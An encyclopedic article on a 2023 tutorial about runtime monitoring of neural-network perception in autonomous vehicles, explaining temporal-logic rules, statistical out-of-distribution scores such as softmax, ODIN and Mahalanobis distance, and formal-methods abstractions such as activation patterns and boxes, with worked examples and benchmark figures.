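# Runtime Monitoring of DNN-Based Perception: the 2023 Tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan

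## The tutorial and the problem of checking perception while it runs

Runtime monitoring of perception means checking, during operation, whether a machine has interpreted its surroundings correctly. A self-driving car usually does this interpretation with a deep neural network (DNN), a function built from many layers of simple units whose parameters are learned from example data. The DNN turns a camera image into a list of pedestrians, cars and bicycles, and the car brakes or steers based on that list. A monitor runs alongside the DNN and warns when an input or output looks untrustworthy.

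Two research communities build such monitors. Machine-learning researchers mostly score how unusual an input looks. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, enclose everything recorded from the training data in a simple set, and the monitor warns about anything outside it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) compares the two approaches. It was a tutorial for the 23rd International Conference on Runtime Verification, held in Thessaloniki from 3 to 6 October 2023, and appears on pages 428–446 of the proceedings, *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, eds., 2023), volume 14245 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science.

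Chih-Hong Cheng and Michael Luttenberger were at the Technical University of Munich when they wrote the tutorial with Rongjie Yan of the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cheng earned a doctorate in Munich and then worked mainly at government research centres (fortiss, Fraunhofer IKS) and industrial ones (ABB, DENSO). According to the University of Oldenburg's profile page *Chih-Hong Cheng*, Cheng is now a professor there and has a part-time appointment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

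### What runtime verification takes for granted

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against a specification while the system runs. For example, a lift's doors must stay shut whenever the cabin moves. A monitor can check this rule by comparing sensor readings of door position and cabin speed many times a second. Rules can also relate events at different times, such as requiring the cabin to arrive within 90 seconds after someone presses the call button. Engineers write such rules in temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common choice because it handles measured quantities and time limits.

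The lift monitor works because its sensors supply the ground truth, meaning what is really the case. Perception has no such source while it runs. If another device on board could reliably report whether a pedestrian stands ahead, the car would use that device instead of the DNN. Training images come with ground truth because people labelled them beforehand, but the images that arrive on the road have no labels. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* also starts from this lack of ground truth and proposes monitoring surrogates of performance instead.

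The specification is often missing too. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as daylight, dry roads or a certain region. Cheng and colleagues concede that for complex autonomous systems, engineers often formalise only part of the ODD and rely on the collected data to imply the rest. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain that people turn to machine learning largely where they cannot write a full specification. For a network that finds runways during landing, they described the ODD mainly as a cone of permitted aircraft positions and angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set, about 64%, fell inside it, so using that data set to define the ODD would have wrongly admitted more than a third of the images.

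Without ground truth, what can go wrong? Cheng and colleagues list four errors in the output for a single image:

- the DNN misses an object;
- it reports a ghost object that does not exist;
- it assigns the wrong class, for instance "car" to a pedestrian;
- it gives the object the wrong size.

They treat strange inputs, such as random noise in place of a road scene, as a separate case. This matters because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so a monitor that is good at spotting strange inputs may still be poor at predicting errors.

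Since a monitor cannot compare the output with the truth, it has to detect errors indirectly, and the tutorial gives four ways to do so. *Redundancy* compares the result with that of another sensor, such as radar. *Domain knowledge* rules out physically implausible results, such as a car that jumps 20 m between two frames a tenth of a second apart, which would require a speed of 200 m/s. *Temporal consistency* compares the DNN's results over successive images. The fourth way is to monitor the DNN's *decision mechanism* through the values its neurons take, and only this one is specific to neural networks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, note that additional sensors introduce their own faults, and they argue for diversity among monitors as well.

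### Why a late warning may be useless

A monitor must also be quick. In the tutorial's example, a perception module processes 10 frames a second and stops detecting an object at time *t*, but the monitor detects the failure only at *t* + Δ. At an assumed speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 3 m per frame, so it travels 24 m before a warning that comes after 8 frames.

Assume further that the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second. From 30 m/s it then needs about 56 m to stop. If it starts braking 24 m late, it is still doing almost 20 m/s at the point where it would have stopped had it braked on time. This is a problem for any design that waits for several suspicious frames before it warns. Object detectors often lose an object for a frame or two and then find it again, which is a reason to wait, but the car travels another 3 m with each extra frame.

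### Notation, and three groups of monitors

The tutorial treats a trained network as a chain of functions, *f* = *f*ᴸ ∘ … ∘ *f*² ∘ *f*¹, one for each of its L layers. Layer *l* computes one number per neuron from the previous layer's outputs. In the simplest kind of network, each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a non-linear function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. For the input (1, 2, −1), a neuron with weights (0.5, 1, 2) computes 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A second neuron with weights (1, −1, 1) computes 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0.

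The values of all neurons in one chosen layer form the feature vector, which is (0.5, 0) in this example. For an input *x* and layer *l*, the feature vector is v(*x*) = *f*ˡ(…*f*²(*f*¹(*x*))…), where vᵢ(*x*) is the value of neuron *i*. The data set *D* consists of input-label pairs that engineers collect from the operational domain and usually split into training, validation and test sets.

Cheng and colleagues sort monitors into three groups. Machine-learning monitors compute scores from the network's output probabilities or from the distance between v(*x*) and typical values. Formal-methods monitors build an abstraction, a simple set such as a box or a collection of bit strings that is guaranteed to contain the feature vector of every input in *D*. Monitors in the third group treat the DNN as a black box and use only its outputs.

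This scheme is slightly untidy because it sorts two groups by community and the third by access to the network. Monitors based on the entropy of the output probabilities therefore fall in the third group, while other scores computed from the same probabilities fall in the first. A survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner sorts monitors by what they observe (inputs, internal representations or outputs), which would keep such scores together. But the tutorial's scheme suits its purpose of comparing how two communities separate inputs they accept from inputs they warn about.

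The tutorial focuses on the DNN, with some attention to pre-processing, such as removing noise from the image, and post-processing, such as deleting overlapping boxes of lower probability. It leaves out hardware faults. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge evidence that these faults can change a network's predictions, but they assign the faults to classical safety engineering under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

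### Monitors that leave the network closed

The third group relies mainly on temporal consistency and on the labels in the training data. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses temporal consistency. It presents a tool that checks a stream of detected objects, each with an identity number, a class, a confidence and a bounding box, against rules in a temporal logic. Ordinary STL is poorly suited to this because the number of objects changes from frame to frame, so the tool's logic adds quantifiers, which allow a rule to begin "for every object in this frame".

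Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give two rules. The first requires any object that has confidence above 0.8 and lies well inside the image to appear in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The second requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. A box 100 pixels wide that moves 60 pixels sideways overlaps its previous position by 40% and passes, but one that moves 75 pixels overlaps by only 25% and triggers a warning.

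The first rule can catch a missed pedestrian too late for the vehicle to react. It checks only objects in the *current* frame, so when a pedestrian drops off the list, the rule isn't violated until the detector finds that person again. If that takes eight frames, the vehicle has already travelled the 24 m. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, neither rule is violated.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried the tool in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They measured computing time but not the share of errors caught, so the experiment supports claims only about speed. Checking the first rule took 7 microseconds with two objects, 14 with five and 540 with ten. The tutorial notes this rapid slowdown, though 540 microseconds is only about half a percent of the 100 milliseconds between frames. A crowded crossing might be a problem,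 because computing time grows exponentially with the number of object identities that a rule's quantifiers refer to.

Rules of this kind also depend on the tracker, the algorithm that matches boxes in one frame to boxes in the next. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed a richer logic for object streams, but explicitly assumed that the tracker gives every object a unique identity across all frames. Without this assumption, the logic would need probabilistic reasoning, which they did not include.

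Chen and colleagues added the training labels as a second point of comparison. They divide the image into regions and build a dictionary that records which regions each class of object appeared in and at what sizes. The dictionary can also cover sequences of frames. In their example, one car moves from region 3, at size 2.8, to region 6, at size 2.9. Another makes the same move with sizes 2.7 and 3. The dictionary merges the two into one entry, with sizes from 2.7 to 2.8 in region 3 followed by sizes from 2.9 to 3 in region 6. If the detector later reports a car making this move with sizes 2.8 and 3.2, the monitor reports an abnormal size because 3.2 is outside the recorded range. If the detector reports a truck in a region where the training data never had one, the monitor reports an abnormal location.

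Chen and colleagues use a different method to detect wrong classes. A standard tracker matches only objects of the same class, so when the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker records a car leaving and a van arriving. They therefore hide the class labels while the tracker matches the boxes, then restore the labels and compare them. They allow one box to match several to avoid false alarms when vehicles are close together. The method is certain to catch a changed label only if the tracker's position error stays within a known bound.

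They tested the monitors on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, with 54 regions per image. First they introduced errors into correct labels. In this table, a false alarm is a warning where no error existed.

| Planted error | Number planted | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 34 | 27 | 5 |
| Wrong size | 50 | 47 | 6 |
| Lost object | 112 | 109 | 10 |
| Changed class | 180 | 180 | 2 |

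Location did worst, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of scenes from which they built the dictionary. This weakness is inherent in the approach, because the dictionary gives the same warning for a false detection in an unusual place as for a real child on an embankment where no training image had one.

They then ran the monitors on the output of a real detector in five scenarios and checked the alarms by hand. In total, 685 alarms were right and 101 were wrong. On these scenes, temporal consistency checks, which compare two frames to find lost objects and changed classes, produced 639 of the correct alarms, while location checks produced 4. Checking the alarms does not show how many errors the monitors missed. The average time per check stayed below 0.1 seconds, but the worst case reached 0.155 seconds, longer than one frame at 10 frames a second, mostly because of the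 relaxed tracking.

Rongjie Yan and Cheng have since returned to the idea with new co-authors. In *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) reorganised it into a spatial check against the training labels and a temporal check between frames. They report that the two checks found most spatial and temporal abnormalities on public data sets with open-source detectors.

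The tutorial also covers three lines of work that go beyond perception. One tries to learn the missing ODD. Hazem Torfah and colleagues ran a trained system in simulation as a black box and learned a decision tree that flags behaviour outside its domain. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* has the same aim and uses a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

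Another line of work predicts violations before they happen. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, forecast a system's path, compute by how much the forecast satisfies an STL rule, and subtract a safety margin based on past forecasting errors. With 99 calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the calibration runs and the monitored run come from the same one. An unfamiliar environment violates this condition, a case that *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses.

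Shielding, the last of the three, blocks unsafe actions while a system is still learning by trial and error. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build the shield from a model learned during that process. They assume that the same actions always have the same result.

It is still difficult to write a rule about an image. To state "the gripper is holding the object" in STL, an engineer first needs a detector for holding, and that detector can fail too. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way around this. A separate pretrained network converts each image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies reference images of the concept,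 and the condition is true while the current embedding is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference embedding. Temporal operators then combine such conditions. In the paper's example, the rule is that the object always remains ungrasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four steps, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The robot grasps the object at the last step, and the monitor reports a violation because the distance exceeds the threshold.

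On a simulated navigation task, the method scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines missed events and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On recordings of real robot arms, it averaged 0.813, against 0.390 for a vision-language model that answered the same questions. In one navigation test, a more cautious threshold set by conformal prediction raised the share of events caught from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered the share of correct reports from 0.87 to 0.79. Kapoor and colleagues admit that people cannot easily interpret these conditions, and that the method fails when the embedding does not separate two concepts. They did not test it on road traffic. The method shifts the specification problem to choosing reference images and thresholds, which is probably easier for an engineer than writing a detector for every concept but still requires labelled examples.

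Monitors without access to a driving network's internal features may perform better than one would expect. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict failures of two driving networks, once from internal features and once from outputs and other data visible from outside. They compared the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For a network that draws lane maps, the monitor that used only outputs reached 0.825, and the best one that used only internal features reached 0.780. For a network that plans the car's path, a monitor that used the planned path, the vehicle's state and the driving command reached 0.924, and one that used internal features reached 0.868. Adding internal features to the outside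 data gave no statistically clear improvement for either network. However, all these monitors learned from labelled failures, and the results do not establish how well either kind works on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

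## Statistical scores from the machine-learning community

Monitors from the machine-learning community compute a score for each input and warn when the score crosses a threshold. They are usually designed to detect out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, though Cheng and colleagues note that the field defines the term ambiguously.

Most of these scores work on an existing network without changing its parameters, so its accuracy stays the same. The simplest score takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the necessary numbers. The scores are also graded, so an engineer who sees too many false alarms can move the threshold and measure how many more OoD inputs then go undetected.

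### The top softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class. The softmax function converts these outputs *o* into probabilities that add up to 1:

σ(*o*)ᵢ = exp(*o*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*o*ⱼ)

For three classes with outputs (6, 3, 3), the top softmax probability is 0.909, and for (12, 3, 3) it is 0.9998. The exponential grows so fast that even a moderate lead for one class looks like near certainty.

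An obvious monitor warns when the classifier's top probability is low. To show its weakness, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Ideally, none would receive a top probability near 1, but about 4,000 received one between 0.95 and 1.

The tutorial credits the discovery of this overconfidence to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, then goes straight to the extra detector they built. This plays down their other main result, that the top probability is useful for ranking inputs even though it is a misleading measure of confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but it usually gave real digits an even higher one. Across five kinds of OoD image, the top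 probability reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.99, where AUROC is here the chance that a random OoD input gets a lower top probability than a random in-distribution one. It also separated correctly classified digits from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.97. Hendrycks and Gimpel called such statistics "surprisingly effective" and offered them as a baseline for others to beat.

Their extra detector takes three steps to build:

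1. They train an ordinary classifier, together with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal features, on in-distribution data.
2. They freeze both.
3. They train a small additional network to tell normal from abnormal inputs, using the features, the softmax output and the reconstruction error.

Unusual features or poor reconstruction can reveal that an image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel made abnormal examples by blurring or rotating training images or adding noise to them, so they needed no real OoD data. The average AUROC on digits rose from 0.93 to 1.00 after rounding.

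On speech recordings with background noise or in another language, it rose from 0.80 to 0.97. But the speech network's error rate was 30.43% on the distorted recordings, compared with 29.69% on the full ordinary test set, so the detector flagged recordings that the network handled about as well as any others. Hendrycks and Gimpel count this as a strength, but in a monitor meant to catch errors, most such warnings would be false alarms.

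### ODIN: temperature and a small push

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that doesn't need the extra detector. ODIN keeps the top softmax probability as the score but changes how the monitor computes it.

The first change is temperature scaling, which divides every output by a constant *T* before applying softmax. This table shows the top probability for three invented sets of outputs.

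| Outputs | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 3) | 0.909 | 0.576 | 0.403 |
| (12, 3, 3) | 0.9998 | 0.909 | 0.552 |
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.440 |

Cheng and colleagues use *T* = 3 and warn when the score is below 0.6, which separates the first two rows. In their experiment, this setting filtered out much of the clothing and maintained performance on digits. But a cutoff of 0.95 at *T* = 1 would separate the first two rows just as well, so for these rows the temperature only makes the threshold easier to set.

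The third row shows a case where temperature helps. Suppose (10, 9, 0) comes from a photograph of a dog, which resembles a cat but not a truck, and (6, 3, 3) comes from an OoD image. The OoD image scores higher at *T* = 1 and slightly higher at *T* = 3, but the dog scores higher at *T* = 10. Liang and colleagues show that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top output and the others, which is 5.5 for the dog and 3 for the OoD image. They used temperatures as high as 1,000 and found little further gain above 100.

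The second change is to the image itself. ODIN computes the gradient of the log score, which shows how the score responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*))

Here *S* is the top softmax probability. The perturbation raises *S*, whereas an adversarial attack alters an image to lower the score of the right class. This helps separate in-distribution images from others because they tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more. The log score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. If two images both score 0.80, ε is 0.0012, and these sums are 100 and 40, the scores rise to about 0.90 and 0.84.

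Papers in this field usually set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution images, then report the share of OoD images it accepts. At this setting, ODIN cut that share from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the OoD images were crops from another collection. The gain was much smaller when the OoD images resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OoD data, and the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

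ODIN also takes more computation than plain softmax, because it needs a gradient and a second pass through the network for each image. Liang and colleagues tuned *T* and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OoD collection, although they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. In later tests on ten small benchmarks, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that ODIN averaged an AUROC of 0.886, below the 0.916 of the plain softmax score.

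### Entropy

The top probability ignores how the rest is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes all the probabilities *p*ⱼ into account and is higher when the prediction is less certain. The tutorial gives two versions:

- Shannon entropy: *H*(*p*) = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ
- generalised entropy: *G*(*p*) = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^γ (1 − *p*ⱼ)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

Shannon entropy and generalised entropy are both zero when one class has probability 1, but generalised entropy with γ = 0.1 is much more sensitive to small departures from certainty. For the outputs (12, 3, 3), where the top probability is 0.9998, Shannon entropy reaches only 0.2% of its maximum for three classes, while generalised entropy reaches 48%. This sensitivity becomes a problem with a thousand classes, because many tiny probabilities add up to a large score. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the most probable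 classes.

### Distances between feature vectors

Other scores use the feature vector v(*x*) instead of the output probabilities. The Z-score measures how far neuron *i* lies from its mean μᵢ over the training data, in units of its standard deviation σᵢ:

*z*ᵢ = (vᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If a neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and the monitor warns about the rest. Box monitors from formal methods also check a range for each neuron, but they take it from the recorded values without assuming a distribution.

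Checking each neuron separately has two drawbacks. First, false alarms accumulate. With 100 independent Gaussian neurons, about 24% of in-distribution inputs would put at least one neuron outside its range. Second, the check misses unusual combinations of values. For example, two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9 usually rise and fall together. The point (2, −2), where one is high and the other is low, is therefore unusual, but it passes both checks.

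The Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account through the covariance matrix Σ:

*d*(*x*)² = (v(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v(*x*) − μ)

For the two neurons, the squared distance at the point (*a*, *b*) is (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19. The distance is 8.9 for the point (2, −2) but only 2.1 for (2, 2).

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this distance to monitor trained classifiers. They computed a mean feature vector for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each input by the distance from its features to the nearest class mean. They justified the Gaussian assumption by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This makes the assumption plausible for a softmax network's features but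 does not prove it.

The tutorial explains only the Mahalanobis distance, but much of the reported success came from additions to it. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the OoD images, compared with 32.5% for plain softmax and 86.6% for ODIN. Adding an ODIN-style change to the image and a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised the distance's detection rate to 96.4%.

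### How the scores perform now

The original scores do poorly on large photographs with many classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports results for 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. At the 95% setting, the top softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OoD images, and entropy accepted over 60%.

The Mahalanobis distance has held up better, with modifications. According to *CORE* (2026), its main weakness is covariance collapse in layers with many neurons. Some combinations of neurons barely vary in the training data, so the inverse covariance matrix magnifies tiny deviations along them. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 helps, and *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution the distance assumes.

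Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on eight networks in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. A Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features accepted the fewest OoD images for six of the networks. The test set contains 655 images that the makers of ImageNet had mislabelled, such as a small fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Even the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of these images at the 95% setting. On 11 older OoD collections, the best score for one strong network accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the images, depending on the collection. The results therefore depend heavily on how closely the OoD images resemble the known classes, as Liang and colleagues had already found.

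The performance of these scores also depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the architecture fixed, trained or collected 56 versions of it, and tested 21 scores on each. No score was best in every case. Several of the top-ranked scores did well on networks trained with the standard recipe and much worse on those trained with newer ones, while scores that use distances or feature statistics were steadier.

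The same experiments confirm that detecting OoD inputs and detecting errors are different tasks. Plain softmax ranked low for OoD detection but separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.848. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples reached only 0.632, and one based on feature statistics from many layers reached 0.500, which is no better than guessing. A monitor that has to detect both OoD inputs and errors on familiar ones probably needs more than one score. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a combined score, SIRC, which adds other information to the softmax score.

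### Object detection

A car needs a score for each box the detector draws rather than one for the whole image. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared scores on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, without retraining it. They used one version trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and one trained on driving scenes (BDD100K). The table gives the AUROC for two sources of unknown objects.

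| Score | Everyday photographs | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.832 and 0.814 | 0.759 and 0.771 |
| ODIN | 0.833 and 0.826 | 0.744 and 0.762 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.580 and 0.554 | 0.881 and 0.871 |
| PLUM, a repaired Mahalanobis distance | 0.915 and 0.945 | 0.951 and 0.975 |

The plain distance performs close to chance on everyday photographs but clearly better than softmax on driving scenes, so a good result on one data set is a poor predictor of results on another.

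Lee, Park and Kang's method, PLUM, makes two main changes. It takes its features from an earlier layer, before the detector discards information not needed for its known classes. It also compares each box only with boxes of known objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. Small or cut-off objects have unusual features even when they belong to a known class, so a single threshold for all boxes flags them too often. In driving scenes, a single threshold set for 5% false alarms on known objects produced rates from 0% to 36.6%, depending on the group of boxes. With PLUM, the rate stayed between 2.6% and 5.8%.

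PLUM still accepted 24% of the unknown objects from one source and 14% from the other in the driving test. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a vehicle. At 10 frames a second with ten known objects in each frame, that rate produces about five false alarms a second.

All these scores share a more basic limit, which is that they apply only to boxes the detector has drawn. If the detector misses an unknown animal on the road, there is nothing to score, and AUROC does not count the miss. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *FindMeIfYouCan*. In the benchmark that Lee, Park and Kang later used, the detector trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the images from one source of unknown objects.

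Montoya and colleagues therefore counted how many labelled unknown objects the detector and score found together. On average across several detectors, the combination found about 14% of the objects that resembled known classes. For the least similar objects, it found about 3% with scores based on the network's outputs and about 9% with scores based on its features. Montoya and colleagues point out that lowering the detector's confidence threshold would provide more boxes to score but also let through more low-confidence detections.

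## Abstractions that enclose the training data, from the formal-methods community

Formal-methods researchers give several reasons for preferring an abstraction of the training data to a score. An abstraction assumes nothing about how neuron values are distributed, whereas the Z-score and the Mahalanobis distance rely on a Gaussian model. It contains every recorded feature vector, so the monitor accepts all the data it was built from. It can also be non-convex, with gaps or separate pieces, so the monitor can warn about inputs whose feature vectors fall in the gaps. Finally, a warning always means that the network is in an internal state that no recorded input produced, although the output may still be correct.

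### Activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each feature vector to a string of bits. A neuron's bit is 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the feature vector (0.5, 0, 1.2) becomes 101. They built the monitor in three steps:

1. After training, they ran all the training images through the network again.
2. For each image that the network classified correctly, they recorded the activation pattern of a layer close to the output.
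3. They stored these patterns in a separate set for each class.

During operation, the monitor looks up the new pattern in the set for the predicted class and warns if it is missing.

The original version keeps one set per class, and the tutorial simplifies this to a single set for all the data. If the network labels a digit "1" but its pattern appeared in training only for sevens, the original monitor warns and the simplified one does not. The original is also guaranteed not to warn only on training images that the network classified correctly.

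The sets can be large, so the monitor stores each one as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one bit and the bit's value determines which branch to follow. Each path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The graph merges identical parts and skips bits that make no difference. For the set {001, 101}, it ignores the first bit and checks only that the second is 0 and the third is 1. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

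Building the diagram is harder than searching it. Its size depends on the order in which it tests the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, so engineers rely on rules of thumb. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the predicted class. They measure this influence by the gradient of the class output with respect to each neuron. In the last layer before the output, this gradient is usually the connecting weight.

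According to the tutorial, Bartłomiej Olber and colleagues (2023) stored all patterns in one large array instead of the diagram and compared each new pattern with every row in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). They also extended the method to convolutional layers, which apply each small filter across the whole image, by condensing each filter's output before converting it to bits. The tutorial ranks the resulting detector among the best of its time.

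### Enlarging the set, and what it costs

A monitor that accepts only exact matches warns too often. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka therefore let the monitor also accept patterns within a small Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two patterns differ. In a BDD, they do this by ignoring one bit at a time. For the set {001}, ignoring the first bit adds 101, ignoring the second adds 011, and ignoring the third adds 000. With 40 neurons, one pattern grows to 41 patterns within distance 1 and 821 within distance 2.

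They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) by monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images.

| Permitted distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, since the paper does not give it. At distance 0, flagged errors make up 7.66% × 10.70% = 0.82% of all images, which is 69% of the 1.19% that the network got wrong.

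Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise that at distance 2 the monitor raises no warning more than 99% of the time, and that nearly a third of its warnings point to real errors. But the last column shows that it misses most errors. Out of 10,000 images with 119 errors, it flags 60 images and catches only 19 errors. The exact-match monitor catches 82 but also raises 684 warnings about correctly classified images.

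Their second test used German traffic signs (GTSRB). As the permitted distance rose from 0 to 3, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 15.0%, 7.08% and 4.58%. The share of flagged images that were misclassified rose from 10.13% to 19.44%, 41.17% and 54.54%. These figures are not enough to calculate the share of errors caught, because the monitor covered only stop signs, while the network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 kinds of sign.

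### Boxes and conditional proofs

A box monitor records a range for each neuron instead of a bit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, and Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, arrived at it independently. In the tutorial's version, the range for neuron *i* runs from *m*ᵢ to *M*ᵢ:

*m*ᵢ = min vᵢ(*x*) − δ, *M*ᵢ = max vᵢ(*x*) + δ

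The minimum and maximum are taken over all inputs *x* in the data set *D*, and δ is a small safety margin. The monitor warns if any neuron's value falls outside its range. It stores only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted these ranges for a mathematical proof of safety. Proving that a perception network never gives an unsafe output is extremely difficult, because the network is large and the proof has to cover every combination of pixel values. Attempts always turn up counterexamples, but these are images that no camera would record, such as ones without texture.

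Their solution was to prove safety only for the later layers, assuming that the feature vector entering them lies inside the box. The monitor checks this assumption during operation. This is an example of assume-guarantee verification, in which a proof about one part of a system relies on a condition that is checked separately.

Suppose the box allows *v*₁ between 1 and 2 and *v*₂ between 0 and 1, and the remaining layers compute 3*v*₁ − *v*₂. The output then lies between 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 and 3 × 2 − 0 = 6. If outputs above 7 are unsafe, the network is safe whenever the monitor does not warn. An input with *v*₁ = 3 and *v*₂ = 0 would produce 9, but the monitor would warn because *v*₁ is out of range.

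Many safety rules also contain a condition about the image, such as "if the road bends right, never steer far left". Since nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the condition from the same feature vector. The proof shows that no vector in the box makes this classifier report a right-hand bend while the network steers far left. It does not cover images of right-hand bends that the classifier misses.

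They applied the method to an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved the rule about steering far left but could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the later layers had discarded information irrelevant to the waypoint.

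Plain boxes were often too coarse for useful proofs, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. If *v*₁ − *v*₂ never exceeded 1.5 in the example above, the largest possible output would fall from 6 to 5.5.

### Several boxes instead of one

A single box is also too coarse when the data form separate groups. Suppose the recorded feature vectors are (1,1), (2,2), (8,8) and (9,9). One box around them allows both neurons any value from 1 to 9, so it accepts (2,8), which is far from all four. Two boxes, one from 1 to 2 and one from 8 to 9 for both neurons, reject it. They also reject (5,5), which a limit on the difference between the neurons' values would accept.

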